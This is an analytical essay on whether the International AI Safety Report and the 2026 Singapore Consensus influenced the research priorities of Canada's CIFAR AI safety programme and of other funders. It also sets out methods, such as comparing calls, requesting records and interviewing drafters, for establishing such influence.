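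CIFAR could plausibly have seen an advance copy of the report. The Research Council that advises CIFAR on the programme includes Benjamin Prud'homme, a vice-president of Bengio's institute, Mila. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) describes Prud'homme as "involved with" the report. CIFAR announced the council on 3 February, four days after the call opened, though its members may have started work earlier.

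Trust, too, was already a theme. In its November press release, CIFAR had said that a lack of confidence in AI safety was holding back Canadian businesses, and the minister had presented the institute as a way to build public trust. The government wanted people to adopt AI, which would explain the focus on trustworthiness even if the report had no influence.

Hemmadi lists three topics for the call:

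| Topic of the first call | On CIFAR's lists in November 2024? | In the January 2025 report? | Another likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Canada's work with other countries' safety institutes |
| Training language models on machine-made data | No | Briefly, as a response to a shortage of training data | Papernot's research |
| Privacy in applications such as health care | Yes | Yes | Papernot works on privacy, and Régis on health law |

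All three topics are in the report, but it is 298 pages long and covers most of the subjects a safety funder might consider. The only topic CIFAR hadn't named in November is machine-made training data. Papernot had co-written a 2024 paper in *Nature* on how models deteriorate when trained on other models' output, so that topic more likely came from Papernot than from the report.

CIFAR named privacy and health care as priorities a month before it appointed Papernot and Régis as directors, so their expertise can't explain the whole list. CIFAR may have chosen them partly because they suited those priorities.

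### What the directors kept and what they left out

*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) covered a webinar that the two directors gave while the call was open. Lowey wrote that the programme was using the "newly released" report to choose topics for its first few months. That can't be quite right for the topics of the call, which had opened on 30 January, but it could be true of topics chosen later.

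Lowey's article also contains the best textual evidence of borrowing in this case. Papernot described research on training more trustworthy AI models, then testing whether they have the desired properties, and then monitoring them. "Training more trustworthy models" and "Monitoring and intervention" are chapter titles in the January report. Lowey also writes that Papernot planned to look at "evidence of additional risks that are emerging", and one of the report's key findings is that "evidence of additional risks is gradually emerging". Few other texts would contain both the chapter titles and that phrase.

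Lowey may have taken some of this wording from the report while writing the article. If the wording was Papernot's, the directors were using the report to explain their programme within two weeks of the report's publication. The report would then have influenced their explanation, but they could have already chosen the topics and then organised them under its headings.

The directors also departed from the report. Its first full edition has a section on environmental risks, but they chose not to fund research on AI's environmental effects, to save resources and keep the programme focused on safety. The report also discusses how people might lose control of AI, but the directors postponed work on longer-term existential risk, the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. They began with current and emerging risks such as deepfakes, privacy and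 bias.

A funder can follow a roadmap without funding everything in it, but setting priorities mostly means choosing which risks come first. The report doesn't rank the risks it covers, so the directors had to get their order from somewhere else. They could have taken it from Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that on launch day Strome named bias and AI-generated disinformation as the immediate concerns. Strome added that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks, which is close to the directors' position three months later.

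CIFAR may also have seen environmental research as belonging to its other programmes. Its 2023 round of Catalyst grants had separate streams for "Responsible AI" and "Energy and Environment".

### The ten projects of June 2025

CIFAR had planned to fund up to six projects but chose ten. The descriptions below condense those in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). The last column gives the area from CIFAR's November 2024 lists that a single coder judged nearest to each project.

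| Project leaders | Project | Nearest area from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and McQuinn | A tool to detect foreign interference | Disinformation |
| Bagheri, Tang and Fung | Protecting knowledge graphs, which supply facts to search tools and chatbots, from false information | Disinformation |
| Park | Stopping image generators from reproducing private data or explicit content | Privacy |
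| Gidel | An automated search for weaknesses in language models | Evaluation |
| Aspuru-Guzik | Safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories | High-risk applications |
| Khomh, Ma and Goebel | Safety tests for models used in robots, cars and software | High-risk applications |
| Bengio | Finding the hidden reasons behind a model's output, as a basis for monitoring AI agents | None |
| Hadfield | Using debate to improve how AI agents reason about social norms | None |
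| Cheung and Guo | Giving programmers more control over AI coding tools | None |
| McIlraith | Turning written rules into formal limits on AI agents | None |

Six of the ten projects continue areas that CIFAR named at the launch. The other four are about understanding or controlling AI systems, which the January report covers at length. Bengio's project is especially close to the report's concluding priority of understanding how AI arrives at its outputs.

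If the report influenced the awards, we would expect to see it in these four projects, but they have other explanations. Researchers proposed the projects, and many had already worked on the same problems. Bengio's project uses generative flow networks, a method developed at Mila under his leadership. McIlraith was already working on AI safety and alignment. AI agents were also becoming common in 2025, so a call for safety research would have attracted proposals about them even without the report.

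In *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, a Canadian Press story on iNFOnews, Régis called AI safety a new field and said Canadian researchers could help define it. Régis didn't describe the programme as carrying out someone else's agenda.

The ten grants were also the smaller part of the year's spending. The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), and the Catalyst projects received C$1 million of it. The other C$1.4 million went to two longer projects called Solution Networks. One is about AI that treats speakers of some dialects unfairly, and the other is about protecting courts from AI-generated content (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). CIFAR's staff named bias and AI-generated content among their concerns at the launch. In early 2025, Hemmadi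 and Lowey had both given a different example of a possible network topic, sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems.

Davidson's review of the year may also show the report's influence. It describes the loss of human control over AI as a kind of malfunction. The January report likewise puts loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", while many other lists make it a separate category. The match is fairly distinctive, but Davidson was describing the programme's aims after CIFAR had chosen all the projects.

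### What Bengio's roles do and do not imply

Few of Bengio's many roles in this case gave him any power over a funding call, so his frequent appearance does not show that the report shaped the programme.

| Role | Power over the Canadian programme |
|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | None, except through people who use the report |
| Scientific director of Mila | Informal; three of the 11 people on the Research Council, including Régis, come from Mila |
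| Chair of the federal Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | Advises the institute on its priorities |
| Leader of a Catalyst project | Decides what one C$100,000 project studies |
| Adviser to the UK's Alignment Project | None over Canadian calls |

Bengio is not on the Research Council. The advisory group is the strongest connection because its terms of reference include advising on the institute's priorities (Government of Canada, *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*). Strome and Deval Pandya, who are both on the Research Council, also belong to the advisory group.

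But the group started too late to affect the first call. The government dates its launch to February 2025, and the minister announced it on 6 March (Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025)), a week after applications closed. Hemmadi's *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (2025) reported that on 10 March one of the group's members, David Duvenaud, still didn't know what it would work on. The group could have influenced the priorities in the next call, in October.

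If the report appears to have set Canada's priorities, that would show Bengio's influence and not necessarily the report's. Without the report, Bengio would still have been one of the most prominent AI researchers in Canada and would probably have given ministers similar advice. Under the counterfactual definition, that makes Bengio a common source of the report and the priorities.

Bengio's grant is even weaker evidence of the report's influence. A funder that had never heard of the report might well have supported his project, which received C$100,000, the same as every other project. His grant also raises a separate question about conflicts of interest, as does the grant to McIlraith, who sat on the Research Council. Members of the federal advisory group must withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict, and the group's minutes record when they do. Brooks's announcement of the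 grants doesn't explain how CIFAR handled such cases.

### The report in the October 2025 call

CIFAR's next call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, opened on 3 October 2025. It invited researchers in the social sciences and humanities to request up to C$70,000 a year for two years. The full report had been public for eight months by then, so CIFAR had plenty of time to use it.

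The report plays a larger role in CIFAR's call than in most, because it helps define the call's scope. CIFAR describes its emphasis as reducing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, along with the social, political, ethical, legal and economic implications "outlined in the final International AI Safety Report 2025". Applicants could still ignore the report fairly safely, because CIFAR also welcomes creative topics that the call doesn't mention.

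CIFAR is "particularly interested" in projects that address the institute's own priorities. Every proposal must explain how it addresses them, but none has to mention the International AI Safety Report.

Reviewers score proposals on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
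| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

The scoring criteria include neither the report nor the institute's priorities, so a researcher could get full marks without having read the report. Reviewers will, however, have read the applicant's explanation of how the project fits the institute's priorities.

CIFAR lists 20 sets of questions that projects might address, in four groups. Some are close to risks in the report, such as AI's effects on jobs and inequality between countries, but a group of social scientists would probably have asked about these without the report. Other questions, such as what we can learn from the history of ideas and rhetoric about safety, have no obvious origin in a scientific assessment. The report also has sections on privacy, copyright and the environment, which CIFAR doesn't ask about.

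The questions on synthetic content more likely came from another document the call links to, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, which Canada and Australia led. According to the Australian Government's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (July 2025), its priorities include techniques that show when content is AI-generated and the effects of such content as it spreads online. CIFAR's questions cover both. Canada had also agreed to use the agenda as a reference when setting priorities, which is at least as strong a commitment as the one in CIFAR's 2024 press release. Since Canadian officials helped write the agenda, "implementing" describes this better than "borrowing".

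CIFAR funded eight projects from the call. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes three on misinformation or political persuasion, and others on subjects such as chatbots that imitate empathy and the certification of AI for professional work. One team is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI because its members think existing safety frameworks overlook Indigenous rights. Davidson doesn't connect any of the projects to the report.

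### Where the institute's priorities came from

If applicants had to address the institute's priorities, the report could still have mattered by shaping them. The October call names five priorities, each of which has a counterpart in the report but also at least one other plausible source.

| Priority in October 2025 | Nearest part of the January 2025 report | Other evidence of where it came from |
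|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | Harm from fake content | A stated focus at the launch; Canada's work with the international network |
| AI alignment | Training more trustworthy models | Canada's contribution to the UK's Alignment Project |
| Safer design, development and deployment | Training more trustworthy models | A broad aim of nearly every safety institute |
| How complex AI systems behave and affect the world | The concluding priority of understanding AI's outputs and decisions | The institute's stated purpose of studying advanced AI |
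| Risk governance | Risk identification and assessment | The minister's briefing of November 2024 |

Synthetic content is the priority with the clearest history. DataGuidance's *Canada*, a summary of the institute's November 2024 launch, lists two kinds of risk that the institute would study: synthetic content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. After two full editions of the report, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page, which officials have updated since July 2026, still describes the institute's focus in almost the same words.

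The UK's influence may have made alignment more prominent in Canada's priorities. In July 2025 Canada committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, and CIFAR joined its coalition of funders. Bengio joined the project's advisory board, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. CIFAR (2026) later announced projects under this commitment, including one that uses statistics for rare events to study occasional failures of AI models, such as jailbreaks. UK AISI wrote the Alignment Project's agenda without citing the report, so Canada could have come to fund alignment research this way without drawing on the report.

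Officials never mention the report when they explain the priorities to ministers. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), they give three priorities for 2025–26: assessing risks, studying how AI systems work and interact with the world, and making systems safer. They repeat these in a December briefing for a parliamentary committee, the Government of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025). (The note has a date of 15 September but describes events in November, so it can't prove that officials had settled the priorities before the October call.)

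Canada's three priorities loosely resemble the report's chapters on assessing risks, training models and monitoring them. But monitoring isn't one of the priorities, and any group of experts might divide the field similarly.

### How likely is it that the report changed the research areas?

The probabilities below are rough judgements about whether the report changed at least one research area or question in each part of the programme.

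| Part of the programme | Evidence for borrowing | Evidence for citing for legitimacy | Evidence for existing plans or a common source | Probability that the report changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas named in November 2024 | The "roadmap" statement | CIFAR could associate itself with a prominent report | Canadian researchers already worked on them | 5% |
| First call | The interim report had been public for eight months | The directors linked the programme to the report | CIFAR had named two of the three topics; Papernot had studied the other | 15% |
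| The institute's priorities | Bengio advised on them | Almost none, since officials didn't cite the report | Earlier government plans and work with other countries | 20% |
| October 2025 call | The report helps define the scope | The report plays no part in scoring | Social scientists would have asked many of the same questions | 35% |

The probability that the October call borrowed from the report starts at the usual prior of 25%. The citation helps define the call's scope but doesn't bind applicants, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems reasonable, which raises the probability to 40%. The missing questions on privacy, copyright and the environment are slight evidence against borrowing, and a ratio of 0.8 lowers the probability to 35%.

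The report probably did not set the programme's priorities. The chance that it supplied most of them is perhaps 5%. The chance that it changed something in at least one of the two calls is between 35% and 45%, depending on how closely the calls are connected. There is a higher chance, perhaps 70%, that it affected how the directors explained the programme.

The idea that the report was cited for legitimacy doesn't fit perfectly either. A government that wanted the report's prestige would have mentioned it in the launch announcement, and CIFAR could easily have mentioned it when it awarded Bengio a grant. The roadmap sentence may just have been a sincere plan. CIFAR made that plan a month before appointing Papernot and Régis to run the programme. They then had seven weeks to open a call, so it would have been natural for them to start with topics they and their colleagues already knew.

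These estimates could easily be wrong. The most important missing evidence is what the advisory group recommended between March and October 2025. If its members proposed priorities from the report, the 20% for the institute's priorities and the 35% for the call should both be far higher.

Later calls may provide a better test. The 2026 edition of the report covers only emerging risks and leaves out bias and privacy, which the Canadian programme has funded from the start. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that Canada is expanding the institute with another C$50 million and that the government's new strategy emphasises "emerging AI risks". Canadian officials were already using that phrase in early 2025, so it is weak evidence that the strategy follows the report. If CIFAR stopped funding work on bias and privacy soon after the report dropped them, that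 would be better evidence that its staff were following the report.

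## What evidence would settle a disputed case?

Based on public documents, there is about a 35% probability that CIFAR's October 2025 call borrowed from the International AI Safety Report, and reading them more closely is unlikely to change that estimate much. Later calls might change it, because a funder that borrows from a consensus document should revise its calls after the document is revised. The funder's own files might too, since they may show when and why each research area was added to the draft.

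### What changed in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July 2026, two months after a meeting on 18 and 19 May. In this edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made four changes that a later call might reflect:

- Societal resilience became a fourth area of research, after risk assessment, development and control. In 2025 it was one section of the part on control. The writers moved it because growing misuse and malfunctions show that preventing harm isn't enough. The new area also covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, and infrastructure for AI agents.
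- The writers tied their priorities to the past year's events. They emphasise misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also want tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it.
- A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility.
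- A note for policymakers sorts the research into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety, and lists the directions that experts "judge most urgent" in each.

The document expresses the hope that it "can inform research funding", and the note makes that easier. A health ministry might not know what to do with "downstream impact assessment", but under mental health it would find a suggestion for real-world trials that start small and expand, as drug trials do.

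Other passages barely changed. The paragraph on scalable oversight still includes a request for "more effective AI debate protocols", with an added statement that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems doing the overseeing. Such passages show how much calls would have changed anyway.

### How to compare calls before and after

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the new emphasis on open-weight models changed what funders ask for. Counting the calls that mention the topic before and after July 2026 isn't enough, since interest in it may have been rising everywhere. A better method compares the change among funders that cite the Consensus with the change among funders that don't:

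effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the shares of the citing funders' calls that include the topic before and after the revision. N₁ and N₂ are the same shares for the other funders. If the share rises from 30% to 60% among citing funders and from 25% to 45% among the others, the estimated effect is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points.

There are too few calls for this comparison to work well. With 20 calls in each of the four groups, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, is about 21 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 350 calls in each group, or 1,400 in total, which is probably more than AI safety funders have ever published. The comparison is still worth making, mainly to identify which calls deserve a closer look.

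The investigator should also sort funders by what they cited before July, because a funder might cite the 2026 edition because it already agreed with the revisions. That could leave almost no funders in the citing group, since neither the Alignment Project's agenda nor Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda cites the 2025 edition. The investigator could instead compare funders that had staff at the May meeting with funders that didn't. The 2026 contributors include people from UK AISI, AI Singapore and Google DeepMind. But staff who attended may have brought their employers' priorities with them, which would be reverse flow.

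Calls from around the time of the meeting should be left out of both the "before" and "after" periods, because participants had a draft before the report was public. Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call is safely a "before" case because its deadline, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, was 17 May 2026, the day before the meeting began.

The investigator should publish the list of revised topics, the rules for a match and the choice of funders before reading any new calls. Otherwise it is too easy to find a match by chance. If the revision contained 40 new details and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing in a given call anyway, at least one would appear 87% of the time. Some public funders make it fairly easy to set these out in advance. UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, a timeline from the UK's main public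 research funder, lists planned calls by expected launch month, so an investigator could write down predictions before the text of a call exists.

### Events that change both texts

The main difficulty is that the same events can change both a consensus document and a funding call. Bengio and colleagues attribute nearly every revision to an event, such as a largely automated series of cyberattacks in 2025 or the spread of agents that act on the web without supervision, and programme officers read the same news. Comparing funders that cite the document with those that don't removes the influence of events only if both groups react to events in the same way, but funders that follow international reports may also be quicker to react to the news.

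Some revisions are less exposed to this problem than others:

| Revision in 2026 | How else it could reach a call | Value of a match as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience as a main heading | UK AISI used the heading in March 2025 | Very low |
| Safety of open-weight models | New model releases and the research on them | Low |
| Doubts about AI systems that oversee other AI | AI companies' own reports on automating safety work | Moderate |
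| The same ten principles for agents, grouped the same way | Few other routes | High |
| A citation of "Bucknall et al., 2005" | Almost none | Very high, but it will rarely happen |

The last row shows a real error. Bengio and colleagues three times date a paper on cooperation over AI safety to 2005, when the correct year is almost certainly 2025. If a funding call gave the same wrong date, that would be near-conclusive evidence of borrowing.

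Societal resilience is the best-known change but the least useful for settling a disputed case, because the AI Security Institute was funding 20 projects on it well before the revision. Bengio and colleagues also link their new area to a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so a funder could have got the idea there. The phrase is also applied to work that has little to do with preparing for AI misuse. Koh (2026), in *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*, describes a grant from a programme for "economic opportunity and societal resilience". The project uses spending data from 1.5 million South Koreans to predict how people will respond to policies such as cash handouts.

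Funding calls that follow advice the news wouldn't suggest are better evidence of borrowing. For example, a rise in AI-generated abuse images would lead most funders to pay for better detection methods. Bengio and colleagues argue that the science of detection is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles to using the tools are standardisation and adoption. If several funders moved money from new detection methods to shared standards soon after July 2026, the news alone would not explain the shift well. The funders might still have heard the argument from the same child-safety experts who influenced the Consensus.

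Timing can also help. If events prompted the changes, some funders should have added the revised topics before the draft existed, and calls should also have included topics that were in the news but not in the Consensus.

### Calls since July 2026

The best test would have been a second round of the Alignment Project, because the first round had a detailed agenda to compare it with. On 20 February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced another round, and UK AISI expected to open it that summer. However, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. UK AISI had also promised to make the thinner parts of the agenda as detailed as the rest in future versions. If it publishes one, readers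 could compare the two versions without waiting for a new call.

Singapore's own funder hasn't provided a test either. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* page was still advertising the 2025 joint call in late August 2026.

The $10 million call for multi-agent safety and the 2026 Consensus both emphasise infrastructure for agents and the failures that arise when agents interact, but on this topic ideas more plausibly went from the Cooperative AI Foundation to the Consensus. Bengio and colleagues repeatedly cite the foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, one of the three papers that inspired the call. The funders also had reasons of their own. In the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, they point to the emergence of agents that different people and companies deploy on shared infrastructure, which is also one of the developments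 behind the Consensus's revisions. Some influence in the other direction is possible, because the call opened on 11 June, according to Granted AI, after the May meeting and before the July report. Someone from Google DeepMind, one of the funders, contributed to the Consensus and could have seen the draft.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a closer match, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, on 24 August 2026. The company offers researchers who study open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service.

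| Direction in the August call | Counterpart in the 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|
| Training models in skills that help defenders more than attackers | AI tools that favour cyber defence |
| Classifiers that find hazardous training data | Shared filters for training data |
| Safeguards that survive later fine-tuning | Unlearning that resists tampering |
| Estimating the worst a released model could do | Testing models after deliberately retraining them for harm |

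Four close matches within two months of publication are only weak evidence of borrowing. The company had just released the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it needed research on exactly these problems. Stephen Casper's research is also a likely common source. He was a lead writer of the Consensus, and the company cites a 2026 paper by Casper and others on open-weight models when it discusses safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The staff could have taken that idea from his research without reading the Consensus. If we put the probability of these matches at 0.8 with borrowing and 0.6 without it, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

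Astralis Foundation's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with applications due by 23 October, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The foundation cites the Singapore Consensus as background, as an example of what such countries have already done, and much of the call concerns policy, which the Consensus excludes. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, due on 31 October, offers funding, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Its stated purpose is to keep AI research from becoming too centralised, which isn't among the main revisions to the Consensus.

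None of these calls is good evidence that the revision changed a funder's research areas, but it is too early to conclude that the revision had no effect. Schmidt Sciences opened its 2026 call nine months after the first Consensus. At that pace, a funder that started a new list in July 2026 would publish it around April 2027.

### What internal records could show

A funder's files could settle a disputed case much sooner. Successive dated drafts with the staff's comments are the most useful, because they come closest to confirming one explanation and ruling out the other. They need careful reading, since a consensus document can lead staff to reword a research area already in the draft or to keep one they would have dropped. Meeting notes may show who proposed each area.

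A margin comment such as "add this, it's in the Singapore Consensus" would be strong but not quite conclusive evidence of borrowing, since the person may have wanted the topic for years and finally found support for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a comment exists if staff borrowed and a 1% chance if they didn't. If the initial probability of borrowing is 25%, finding the comment would raise it to 91%. Not finding one in a complete set of files would lower it only to 19%, because people often make such suggestions aloud.

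Public funders may have to release some of these records. Anyone can make a request under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department. Officials normally have 20 working days to reply. They can refuse if finding the records would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work, so a request for every email about a call will probably fail. A request for the March and June 2025 versions of the Challenge Fund's priority areas, with any comments that mention the Singapore Consensus, has a better chance.

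Several exemptions might apply, including section 35, which covers the development of government policy, and section 36, which protects "free and frank" advice. Under both, officials usually have to weigh the public interest in releasing the material against the harm. The case for secrecy tends to weaken once the decision is final, so it makes sense to ask after a call has closed. Other exemptions protect personal data, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence.

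The 2022 law that created ARIA left the agency outside the Freedom of Information Act, and the other funders of the multi-agent call are private. Outsiders can therefore learn how these funders chose the call's topics only if the funders explain.

Canada's Access to Information Act gives citizens, permanent residents and anyone present in the country a right to federal records for a C$5 fee. The department normally has 30 days to reply but can extend that. CIFAR describes its programme as "independently leading" research and as a "core component" of the government's institute, but CIFAR is a charity, not a federal department. A request would therefore have to go to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which may not have CIFAR's drafts.

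Section 21 of the Canadian law allows officials to withhold advice and accounts of deliberations for 20 years. The exemption doesn't cover reports by outside consultants or advisers, so the federal AI advisory group's written recommendations might be easier to obtain than officials' notes about them. Those recommendations are the main evidence missing from the CIFAR case. Officials must generally withhold what foreign governments gave them in confidence, which could include drafts of international research agendas.

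The exemptions therefore tend to protect the comments and advice that would be most informative. Even a heavily redacted release may show how many versions there were and when staff last changed the list, which is sometimes enough to rule out borrowing.

### How to interview the people who wrote a call

Asking drafters whether the Singapore Consensus influenced them is easiest, but their answers are probably the weakest evidence. Most people would rather attribute a decision to a hundred experts than to a conversation with a friend or a donor's preference. They could also be sincere but mistaken, since a drafter who has spent a year presenting the call alongside the Consensus may come to remember the two as connected.

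People are also poor at identifying what influenced them. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but they talked about quality and nobody gave position as a reason. A programme officer may likewise remember a topic's merits and forget that it was first on a colleague's list.

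A funder's account of its sources is more convincing when those sources carry little prestige, because a funder looking mainly for legitimacy would have chosen more prestigious ones. Astralis Foundation, for example, credits several blog posts and a podcast for its view of how soon AI could automate AI research.

Questions about rejected topics avoid some of these problems. Nobody needs a respectable origin for a topic that never appeared in the call, and the reasons for dropping it show what standards the staff were applying. An interviewer could proceed in this order:

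1. Ask what the staff had open or printed out when they wrote the first list, without naming any document.
2. Ask which topics they seriously considered and left out, who proposed each one, and who objected.
3. Show them 20 topics missing from the call and ask which ones they discussed. Ten come from the consensus document, five from a rival list, and five from neither.
4. Only then ask about the consensus document, including when they first read it.
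5. Ask for a dated email or draft that supports the most important answers.

The mixed list in the third step helps correct for people who say yes to everything. If the drafters remember discussing seven of the ten topics from the consensus document and one of the other ten, they probably worked through the document. If they remember half of each group, their answers are of little use. Interviewing at least two people separately would also help, especially if one has left the organisation and has less reason to defend the call.

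### A table that funders could publish

Funders could make most of this investigation unnecessary by publishing the origin of each research area with the call. The entries below are invented.

| Research area | Source | What staff changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for open-weight models | 2026 Singapore Consensus | Limited it to safeguards that survive fine-tuning | Programme officer |
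| Identity systems for AI agents | An adviser's 2025 paper; staff later found it in the Consensus | Added two example projects | Head of programme, on the adviser's suggestion |
| Tests that models can't recognise as tests | The funder's 2025 call | Took new wording from the Consensus | Programme officer |
| Interpretability | The funder's 2025 call | Nothing | Carried over without discussion |
| Watermarking (left out) | 2026 Singapore Consensus | Dropped, because another funder supports it | Head of programme |

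This hypothetical funder borrowed one area from the Consensus and wrote new wording for another, which the phrase "informed by the Singapore Consensus" would have hidden. Applicants working on watermarking would also learn from the table that the funder doesn't consider the subject unimportant and that another funder may be interested.

Filling in the table takes little time if staff do it as they write the call. At half an hour for each area, the table for a call with ten areas would take five hours. Reconstructing the same information a year later could take days and would depend on people's memories, which also make interviews unreliable. Joint calls would take longer because every partner would have to agree on the account.

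A more serious objection is that publication might make people less candid. An academic adviser may not want colleagues to know who argued against funding their subject, and staff may discuss disagreements by phone to avoid leaving a written record. The funder could end up with worse advice and worse records. Naming roles instead of people would only partly reduce this risk, since everyone may know who advised a small programme. Funders could also publish the rows on rejected topics after awarding the grants, but applicants would then learn about them too late.

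The table could also become another way to cite for legitimacy if staff credit the Consensus with an area that came from an adviser. A funder could discourage this by keeping the earliest dated draft of each area and having an outsider check random rows. If three of ten rows were false, checking two would catch at least one false row 53% of the time, and checking four would catch one 83% of the time.

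The source and the changes seem worth publishing for nearly every call, since they reveal little about who argued with whom. The case for naming individual advisers is much weaker. Astralis named its call's two drafters and six advisers, so some funders are willing to do this, but its list doesn't show who proposed or opposed each topic.
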